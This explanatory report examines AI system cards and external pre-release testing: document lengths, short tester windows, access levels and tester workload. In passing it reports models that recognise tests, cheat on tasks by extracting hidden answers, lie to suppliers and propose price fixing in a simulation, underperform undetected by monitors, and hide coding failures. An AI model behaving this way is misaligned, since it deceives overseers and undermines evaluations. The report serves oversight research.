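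| Alignment, honesty, reward hacking | 74 | 119 | 49 |
| Catastrophic-risk tests | 25 | 42 | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Safety when acting as an agent | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| Model welfare | 9 | 34 | 27 |
| Ability benchmarks | 0 | 56 | 40 |
| Summary, introduction, appendix | 9 | 27 | 20 |
| Total | 147 | 319 | 212 |

The card grew by 172 pages between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5. A third of that growth was a new section of ability benchmarks, which show customers how well the model works but contribute less to the safety case. Alignment accounted for another 45 pages, and model welfare, which concerns whether the model has experiences or preferences that matter for its own sake, accounted for 25. The cybersecurity section got slightly shorter, even though Anthropic considered Fable 5's underlying model its most capable yet at cyber tasks.

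The later cut shortened the card by a third, but not evenly. Alignment accounted for 70 of the 107 pages removed. White-box tests went from about 20 pages of their own in Fable 5's card to about four in Fable 5.1's. Fable 5's card had a section of about 14 pages on evaluation awareness, and Fable 5.1's has none under that title. Four headings in the older card named UK AISI as the source of the results. No heading in the newer one does, though Anthropic still reports outside testing by METR and others. Whether readers lost anything useful depends on what the missing pages contained.

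Some pages need almost no reading, such as the last three pages of Fable 5.1's card, which list websites that Anthropic blocked during one benchmark so that the model could not look up the answers. Other pages repeat a test for several models. According to *Why Claude Opus 4.7 System Card is 232 Pages*, the Opus 4.7 card covers nine areas, each with its own methods, and compares the model with its predecessor and the more capable Mythos Preview.

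### Twenty-two cards side by side

Campsie and colleagues published the fullest comparison across developers, a study of 22 cards, in the newsletter Free Systems. They wanted to know whether the most useful parts of hundreds of pages would fit on something the size of a Pokémon card. Their online set has since grown to 28 models, 16 of them from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The study's 22 documents total roughly 476,000 words, an average of about 21,600 each. The study also gives an average of about 30,700 words per system card, but 22 documents of that length would total about 675,000 words. Most likely, the higher average covers only the documents called system cards and leaves out shorter ones called model cards. At most 15 documents averaging 30,700 words would fit within the total. If there were 14, the other eight would average about 5,800 words, which is plausible for a short model card.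 The study does not report how many documents went into the higher average, so 30,700 is best read as the length of a typical long card.

Anthropic's documents were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest card was Astra's, which Free Systems puts at 28,000 words. xAI had published no extensive card for any Grok model before Grok 4.6 in August 2026.

More importantly, the study finds that the documents are hard to compare. Some developers report dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. Even on a shared benchmark, developers may let their models reason for different lengths of time or attempt different subsets of the questions. Many tests are also specific to one company. The study does not criticize companies for this, since a new risk may need a new test, but these differences mean that two long cards can contain very little directly comparable evidence.

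Scores on older benchmarks are also bunching near the top, where small differences mean little. Switching to harder tests solves that problem but makes trends difficult to follow. Between its June and September Fable cards, Anthropic dropped SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and moved from version 2.1 to version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. OpenAI retired two older tests of resistance to hidden malicious instructions because recent models scored nearly perfectly. It also warns that readers should generally not compare Astra's safety scores with those in earlier cards, because the test questions, policies and graders change over time.

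This adds work for reviewers that page counts don't measure. Even someone who has read Fable 5's card closely has to work out which tests changed in Fable 5.1's, and whether a better score reflects a better model or a different test.

### From counts to workload

A card of 30,700 words every eight days is about 3,800 words a day, or roughly 15 minutes of reading at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. Technical text takes longer, and this estimate leaves out risk reports, safety frameworks and separate papers. But even four times as many words, read at half that speed, would take only about two hours a day. The amount of reading therefore doesn't put scrutiny out of reach for someone who does it full time, though it is a much bigger obstacle for a journalist or academic who has an afternoon.

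The biology section of the Claude 4 system card reported more than ten evaluations in 16 pages, including a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire bioweapons. A specialist could read those pages in under an hour but would need far longer to judge whether each test was good, and longer still to repeat the tests.

Testers' work grows with the number of models and versions of each model, and hardly depends on how long the documents are. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but a tester has to use Fable to check the public safeguards and Mythos to see more of what the model can do. Anthropic also gives some outside evaluators versions with and without training to refuse harmful requests. One release can therefore require testing three or four systems.

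Corrections and additions after release give reviewers more work. The summary of Fable 5's card rated the alignment risk "low", while the relevant section rated it "very low", until Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, 16 days after release. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card about dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. This was a new product with new ways to go wrong, but a count of models or cards would not include it.

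Reviewers can also lose access to a model after its release. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the card, records that access to both models stopped on 12 June, three days after launch, because of a US export-control directive. Outsiders could still read the card's 319 pages, but they could not run the models to check them.

Page counts are also misleading when a company publishes nothing. xAI released Grok 3 without a card, which added no pages to read but left outsiders with more to find out for themselves. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. The release counts exclude any model that is still available only to its developer's staff.

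## How much time and staff outside testers have

Outside testers have usually had three days to three weeks with a new frontier model before its release. For many models, neither the developer nor the testers have published a figure. Most of the figures in the table below come from miclchen's Substack post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which draws on system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the post, and miclchen spot-checked it. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's system card, and the last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

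| Model | Release | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Experts chosen by OpenAI | Recruiting began about 7 months before launch |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers chosen by OpenAI | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
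| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days |

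The first two rows are hard to compare with the rest because OpenAI recruited individual experts to probe GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the dates show when that work began, not how long each expert spent on it. From September 2024 onwards, testing periods vary a lot but don't steadily shrink. METR had six days with o1-preview and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. SecureBio's time more than doubled between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The published figures don't confirm what testers told Axios, that their time had fallen from weeks to days. The testers may still be right, since the unpublished periods could be the shorter ones.

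The outside testing periods Anthropic has published have all been short. According to miclchen, Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround".

METR (2026) doesn't state how many days its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol took, though it lists what OpenAI provided: the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire.

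Some outside testers get no time with a model before its release. UK AISI was reportedly left out of pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time this has happened with an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). METR did test the model, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings on automated AI research were consistent with its own.

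Outside testers who get access to a model may still have little time to work on it. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before launch, worked on it for three weeks and delivered preliminary results six days before the release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the counterpart to UK AISI, had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming. SecureBio gave OpenAI its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra after four days. OpenAI then supplied updated versions on 6 November, which left SecureBio one week to work with them before its final report.

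### Claude Opus 4.6

On 24 January 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version saved before training was complete. It provided a second checkpoint on 26 January and released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than those dates suggest.

In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's aims without substantial further experiments. Because it expected those experiments to take a long time to develop, it gave no formal assessment. According to the summary Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's card, the testing should not be treated as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

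Apollo's reasoning rests on the principle that an observation helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. A model with good aims would behave well in a test, but so would a model with bad aims that recognised the test and tried to pass it. Suppose the chance of good behaviour is 99% for the first model and 95% for the second. Good behaviour then multiplies the odds that the model's aims are good by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If a model with bad aims didn't recognise the test and behaved well only half the time, the same observation would nearly double the odds.

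UK AISI reported results on Opus 4.6 after three working days. It had the model act as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, watched for attempts to sabotage safety research, and found no sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's methods for this kind of test. UK AISI also measured how well Opus 4.6 and two earlier models could tell its simulations from real use.

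| UK AISI's measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies the test in a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single test as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refuses safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested about a fifth as often as the older models, but when UK AISI asked, it recognised single tests at least three times as often. Counting only the spontaneous remarks would have made it seem less aware of being tested. Apollo saw many such remarks and UK AISI saw few, possibly because they used different tests and snapshots of the model.

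UK AISI acknowledged that the model's awareness of being tested complicated its results too. It added that the model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when confident it wouldn't get caught. The test was still useful because it could have exposed a model that sabotaged research openly, and it showed that Opus 4.6 was more willing than its predecessors to help with safety work.

The institute could run existing methods and compare the results with those for earlier models, but Apollo thought it needed experiments that didn't exist yet. With more time, Apollo could have tried to develop them, though nobody knows whether they would have worked.

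Anthropic's own researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test and then repeated some of their behaviour tests. Outside testers would need much deeper access than a chat window provides to do the same.

### What more time allows

METR's measurement of the length of tasks a model can complete is a good example of the work testers must fit into the time they have. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps. Staff first connect the model to their systems and fix any problems with the connection. They then use a small practice set of tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Next they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all.

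Those runs should take about a day, but the infrastructure often breaks or the tasks need repairs. Software and staff then look for runs in which the model cheated, and several people check each suspicious run. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, so a seven-day window is barely long enough even for a test that METR has already built and run many times.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses. In that time, testers can use public benchmarks and known attack methods, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. A longer window lets them build tests for the particular model, debug them and run them enough times to trust the results. This reduces both false alarms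 and missed dangers.

Repeated runs matter most for detecting rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, testers who make 500 runs have a 39% chance of seeing it. They need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. These figures are correct only if the runs are independent and the model behaves as it would in real use, so more runs won't solve the problem Apollo had with Opus 4.6.

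Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. At each one, testers also keep whatever the levels below it provide.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Query it, read its reasoning, try versions without safeguards | Basic facts about training data, settings and safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
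| 2, grey-box | Retrain it on their own data, see the probability of each word it might produce | Test methods and detailed settings | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
| 3, white-box | Inspect and change its internal activity | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

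They think developers could offer the second level today without much security risk. But even the first level calls for 20 business days, the period described as appropriate for most tests in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Of the testing organisations' windows above, only METR's with GPT-5 comes close. METR received that model 20 weekdays before launch but may not have kept access for the whole period.

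Deeper access can partly make up for limited time. A tester who can see the probability of each possible answer needs fewer repeated runs to estimate how often the model will give a dangerous one. But deeper access takes time to use, and Charnock and colleagues don't consider access and time interchangeable. If a developer hands over thousands of pages of internal results a week before launch, testers can use little of that material.

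Long testing windows also have drawbacks. The developer's staff have to supervise the testing, and the release may be delayed. The developer may also keep changing the model, so testers may spend weeks on a version that differs from the one released. UK AISI tested an earlier version of Opus 4.6, but later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

More time won't make a test useful if the model has become too capable for it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's tasks than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR tried three ways of accounting for the cheating when it estimated the length of tasks Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need.

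| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It relied instead on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was unlikely to be far beyond other leading models. Another week of running the same tasks would probably have changed little. METR needed harder tasks that were also harder to cheat on, and it would have had to build them before the model arrived.

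Outside testers can't answer some questions however long the testing window is. METR writes that they can't tell from a traditional pre-release test whether training has taught a model to evade its developer's monitoring, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model.

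### Shared access, rising costs and goodwill

Testers described several other limits to Axios in July 2026. Developers often give several testers one shared connection to the model, with a cap on use. The testers quickly reach the cap and can't make enough runs before release. For example, a tester might have three weeks but be able to make only 500 of the 3,000 runs it needs.

Computing costs are also rising because harder tests give models longer tasks, which use more computing power. Some tests are also expensive to build. A client asked EquiStamp, a model evaluation company run by Chris Canal, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, one that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws.

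Canal said that to build the benchmark responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark with 20 flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. But the model would then be probing other people's systems, which is one of the dangers such tests are meant to measure.

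Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed most of these problems on access being voluntary for companies. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. On this view, a tester can't easily insist on three weeks or a private connection, because the developer can refuse or choose someone else next time.

METR's arrangement with OpenAI for evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on trust. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. Both sides understood that the review was meant to check for confidential information, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

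Chan's explanation fits the short windows and shared connections better than the costs. A law that guaranteed access wouldn't pay for computing power or software flaws. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers may also lack staff to supervise testers. They suggest that each developer appoint one person to coordinate outside testing and follow a common standard, so the two sides spend less of the window negotiating terms.

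### How many reviews run at once

Little's law, from queueing theory, can be used to estimate the load on testers. It states that L = λW, where L is the average number of reviews under way, λ is the rate at which new models arrive and W is the average time a review takes. The seven major developers together released a flagship every 8 days in the first half of 2026. If each review takes 28 days (20 business days), a tester who follows all seven has an average of 28/8 = 3.5 reviews under way. A tester who follows only Anthropic, which had a release every 29 days, has 28/29, or about one.

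| Time between releases | 7-day review | 14-day review | 28-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days (all seven developers) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 16 days (Anthropic and OpenAI) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 29 days (Anthropic) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 61 days (Anthropic's major models only) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The calculation assumes that testers review every release, start as soon as they receive each model and keep up over the long run. Releases don't have to be evenly spaced, but the law gives only an average. Four companies released models within three days in September 2026, and a tester who spent 28 days on each model would have had at least four reviews running at once. A team staffed only for the average would have missed some of those release dates.

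The average review could be shorter, because not every model needs a full one. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5, so METR could build on its earlier conclusions. If one release in four needs a 28-day review and the others need 7 days, the average is about 12 days, and L across all seven developers falls to about 1.5. The load rises if testers have to examine several versions of each model separately.

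Dividing the work by subject doesn't reduce these numbers. If SecureBio covers biology and METR covers autonomy for all seven developers, each still has 3.5 reviews running at once. Dividing the work by developer reduces the numbers, but then each team needs experts in every subject.

A team that runs one 28-day review at a time can finish about 13 a year. With one release every 8 days, there would be about 46 a year to review, so the team would cover fewer than three in ten. It could cover them all by spending 8 days on each. UK AISI had about that long with Opus 4.5, as did SecureBio with GPT-5.5, although the developers' launch plans probably affected the length of those reviews more than the testers' workload did.

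METR already has to leave some models out. It says that because its capacity is limited, it may publish a measurement some time after a release or skip the release. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models it had not measured. It had published its measurement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after launch, but took 25 days for Opus 4.5 and 15 for Opus 4.6. Those results were still timely enough to be useful. The Opus 4.5 measurement, for example, came out seven weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. At Anthropic's later pace of a release every 29 days, a 25-day wait would leave four days before the next release.

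More money wouldn't immediately fill the gap, because the work needs scarce experts. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

That standard suits an inspection of a whole company better than a test of one model's biology knowledge, but it means broad reviews need many people. If each review needed one full-time expert in each of eight roles, an average of 3.5 reviews at a time would occupy 28 experts, leaving nobody to cover busy weeks or design the next set of tests.

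### Tests that keep up

Automated tests run after release can keep pace. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that combines benchmark scores into an index, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall on 17 November 2026, the day OpenAI released it. In early December, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three weeks earlier, cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

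Such tests are good for comparing models, because an outside company can give every model the same tasks and rerun them when a developer changes something. Anthropic has released a free tool, Petri, that lets anyone compare models' behaviour this way. In Anthropic's comparison for the Opus 4.6 system card, AI auditors ran the same 362 investigations on each model, and three models from different developers scored the results.

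A test of ability can also reveal bad behaviour that nobody was looking for. Andon Labs, an outside tester, had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business to see how much money it could make. The model lied to suppliers, proposed fixing prices with its competitors and considered withholding a $3.50 refund it had promised a customer. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise profit, so the result is weaker evidence of how it behaves under ordinary instructions.

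Even automated scores need some human checking. A month after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a better cheating detector and found 11 more unintended solutions in one version of a web-search benchmark. It blocked the leaked answers, reran those problems and lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. That correction was small, but METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating.

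Public tests are weakest at finding faults that a safeguard covers. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's main virology test, which gave little sign of a new problem. SecureBio found a more serious problem when it tested whether the model would help someone evade the screening companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA.

OpenAI normally uses separate filters to block such requests. With those filters off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this before launch, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Even before this fix, the version with normal safeguards had blocked every request, so someone testing only the public product would have missed the weakness. It would have mattered if an attacker had got past the filters, or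 if OpenAI had turned them off for a trusted customer.

Models can also hide their abilities. OpenAI reports that when it pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring in tests, the model could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it. Those monitors read the model's chain of thought, which outsiders who test only the public product often can't see in full. An automated test on release day could record such a model's low score without showing that the model had underperformed on purpose.

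## Who reads the safety documents, what they catch and how far AI can help

Anyone can read a system card on the day it comes out, whereas testers need access that a developer can refuse. About 23 flagship models came out in the first half of 2026. At 240 words a minute, reading a 30,700-word card for each would take about 49 hours, or just under two hours a week. Checking the claims in them takes far longer.

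### The cost of judging

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests. To judge that figure, a reader has to find out who wrote the requests, who graded the answers, whether separate filters were running, and how the previous model did under the same conditions. Some of that information may be forty pages away or in another document, and some may not be public.

An experiment with research proposals gives a rough idea of how much time expert judgement takes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether AI models can tell good AI safety research from bad. For comparison, ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals in batches of 15. For each batch, a researcher worked alone for 90 minutes, then spent an hour discussing disagreements with a partner. Four researchers scored each of the nine batches, which took about 90 hours in total, or 40 minutes of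 expert time per proposal. The total is almost twice the time it would take to read 23 long system cards.

The experts also disagreed a lot. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 68% by letting the researchers talk and then keeping only the judgements they felt strongly confident about. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the text. A system card gives a reader more evidence because it reports finished tests instead of plans. But a person reading a card alone and in a hurry can also misread it, and has no partner to point out the mistake.

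### Who reads, and how soon

Reviewers of system cards rarely report how long they spent, but publication dates set an upper limit. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), written on holiday and published four days later, covered the card under 20 headings. Ten days after the release, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported users' reactions to the model. Most were negative because Astra, though it solved very hard problems, often failed to work out what the user wanted.

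Mowshowitz interprets results as well as summarising them. OpenAI reported that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. He took this as bad news, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so a steady score could hide a decline. He also noticed that some biology scores had slipped, and worried that the model might be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. A reader can't settle suspicions like these. Mowshowitz wrote only a couple of sentences about OpenAI's controls for internal use, which outsiders can't see.

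Academic groups are slower but compare more documents at once. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviews documentation from five frontier developers, consulted on 12 December 2025. By then xAI's card for Grok 4.1 was 25 days old and OpenAI's for GPT-5 was about four months old. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro the day before. A late comparison can still reveal habits that persist from one model to the next, such as leaving out the same topic, but it comes too late to warn anyone about a particular model.

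Journalists can be the quickest to catch a finding, especially when the developer has put it near the top of the document. On the day GPT-6.2 was released, the technology site The New Stack reported that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures (Owen, 2026, *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*). OpenAI had already written in the card's opening overview that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

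| What the reader examined | Published | Reader | Date read or reviewed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 card | August 2025 | Mamirov and colleagues | 12 December 2025 | About 4 months |
| Grok 4.1 card | 17 November 2025 | Mamirov and colleagues | 12 December 2025 | 25 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 card | 1 September 2026 | Mowshowitz | By 10 September 2026 | At most 9 days |
| GPT-6.2 card | 17 November 2026 | The New Stack | 17 November 2026 | Same day |
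| GPT-6.2 card | 17 November 2026 | Mowshowitz | 21 November 2026 | 4 days |

Four days is quick enough to be useful for almost any model. The weakness is that few people do this kind of reading from start to finish. If, for example, a careful reader has a 30% chance of catching a given error, five people reading the card independently have an 83% chance that at least one of them catches it. The chance stays at 30% if four of the five read the first person's review instead of the card.

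One person also has to choose what to skip. Mowshowitz concentrates on what is new and important, and tries to leave out anything that looks the way a reader would expect. He could hardly get through a long card in four days otherwise. But a wrong number can look ordinary. The wrong HealthBench scores in GPT-6 Astra's card, for example, stood for 19 days. A single writer also has to postpone some topics. In the week of the GPT-6.2 card, Mowshowitz put off covering the proof of the Riemann hypothesis until the following week.

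### Two missing cards

A missing document should be the easiest fault to catch, because the reader needs only a list of what should exist, not expertise in biology or hacking.

Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most capable model yet but launched it in late March 2025 without a system card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no card, and Nolan and Kahn (2025) made its absence public in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

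Nolan and Kahn compared the launch with Google's promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report with every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety tests, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google did not answer a question about whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

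Google published a card later that spring. The reporters had noticed it was missing within about two weeks of the launch, but the model was in public use the whole time. OpenAI had also published its card for Deep Research, its web research tool, weeks after releasing the product.

Readers took much longer to notice the second gap. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro but published a system card only for Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (SOTA means state of the art) that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks that bear on catastrophic risk. They could find no published safety results for it. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, Pro scored 83.3%, against 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

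They had found the problem by accident. While they were evaluating another company's model, their AI assistant ran a set of biology questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking, and spent $6,000. The scores were surprisingly high. When the pair looked for OpenAI's own figures to check them against, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, had no card either. They guess that for at least two months, until Opus 4.6 appeared, it was the best model at some biology tasks that could also help someone do harm.

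Readers then caught a mistake in the post, commenting that OpenAI had treated its Pro models this way since at least o3-pro and that other people had complained at the time. They added that Pro was probably the same model as Thinking, with extra software that runs several attempts and picks the best. Mahajan and the co-author put a correction near the top of the post but stood by their recommendations.

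OpenAI had explained in the GPT-5 card why it did not repeat the safety tests on the Pro version. Pro was the same model with a setting that let it work on a question several times in parallel, so OpenAI treated the base model's results as strong proxies. That is a fair argument about a model's tendencies. If the base model nearly always refuses to help someone make a weapon, choosing among several of its answers probably won't change much.

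That argument is weaker when applied to ability. If a model solves a hard problem in 20% of its attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one solution 89% of the time. The system still has to recognise the right answer, so the real gain is smaller, but it could be enough to push a model over a danger threshold. OpenAI evidently recognised this, because it ran its biology tests on the Pro version of GPT-5, whose base model was close to the "High" threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether it did the same with GPT-5.4 Pro. In a complaint about o3-pro, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, said that a company should disclose when it decides retesting isn't worth the time.

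One commenter proposed a way to test the proxy argument without OpenAI's help. An outsider can ask the ordinary model each question many times, have a model choose the best answer, and compare the resulting score with the score from a single attempt. Mahajan and the co-author suggest a broader effort, in which a team of one to three people would run existing safety tests on every major model released without a proper card. They think the main obstacle is the cost of running the tests.

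Neither idea would have taken much skill or speed. Readers noticed the gap with o3-pro, but two people had to rediscover it several models later because an assistant picked the wrong model.

### Errors in published cards

It is hard to find cases where a reader caught an important error in a published card and the developer then corrected it. Developers do correct their cards. Anthropic corrected the alignment-risk rating in Fable 5's card, and OpenAI keeps a public change log for the GPT-6.2 card. But it isn't clear that an outside reader prompted any of the corrections described so far.

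A reader took days to publicise the passage in Fable 5's card about limits on helping to build AI models. This is the closest case to a reader catching an error, but there was none to correct because Anthropic had disclosed the limits accurately.

There are few known cases of readers catching errors in the cards. This could mean that the cards contain few serious errors, but it seems at least as likely that readers can't spot the errors, because a wrong figure often looks wrong only to someone who has the raw results or can repeat the test. The HealthBench mistake, for example, was in a published table of scores, and a reader would have needed to run the benchmark to find it.

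Readers can also overlook a result that a developer has stated openly. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's AI models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. The report startled many people, and their reaction surprised Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) About six weeks earlier, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 had included an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15-fold and 1.3-fold for the year, and by Mowshowitz's account METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

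People may have had good reason to discount a company's estimate of its own progress until METR, with access to internal data, reached a similar one. If so, the episode shows how little people trust unchecked figures more than it shows a failure to read them. Even so, a reader who believed the September card would have been better informed for six weeks.

### What AI does cheaply

AI can already do much of the searching and cross-checking. Mamirov and colleagues built software that scores how complete a developer's documentation is. They first listed what good documentation should contain, in 8 sections and, by their count, 23 subsections, though their scoring table lists 36. They then weighted each item, with safety tests making up 25% of the total and critical risks such as weapons and hacking another 20%.

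For each item, the software writes search queries and collects passages from system cards, technical papers, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then separately label the item as covered in detail, only mentioned or absent, and the majority label stands. Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models this way for less than $3 in total. A person would have struggled to find the right passages, because information about a model's use appeared under 97 different headings in a sample that included 100 cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

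Coverage of deception was especially poor. The topic is worth 4 points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200. Most developers scored below 60% overall, while xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%.

xAI's high score is a reason for caution, because at that time it had not published an extensive card for any Grok model. The software checks whether a developer covers a topic in specific terms. It doesn't check whether the specifics are true or whether the test was any good, so a detailed and mistaken account would get full marks. Taking a vote among three models helps only if they make different mistakes. Mamirov and colleagues accept that developers might write for the score, and reply that vague statements earn less. This makes padding less profitable but does nothing about errors.

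Still, software of this kind could have found the missing cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro within minutes on release day, by comparing the models on sale with those named in the documents. It could also have caught the inconsistency between "low" and "very low" in Fable 5's card, or listed every test that Anthropic dropped from the next card. Mahajan and the co-author guess that someone could build a basic card-reading tool in about two hours.

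Their post gives a small example of what such a tool could do. When they compared three companies' benchmark scores, Claude warned them that the scores were not strictly comparable because the companies had run some of the tests with different tools. An AI assistant also made the $6,000 mistake in the same project, which is a good reason for a person to check the output.

### Whether AI can weigh the evidence

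Models have done much worse when asked to judge quality. For the TASTE benchmark, Baig and colleagues used their researchers' scores to build 92 pairs of proposals, then asked models which proposal in each pair was better. In each pair, a researcher who was strongly confident after discussion had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, agreeing with the researcher on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree on 77%.

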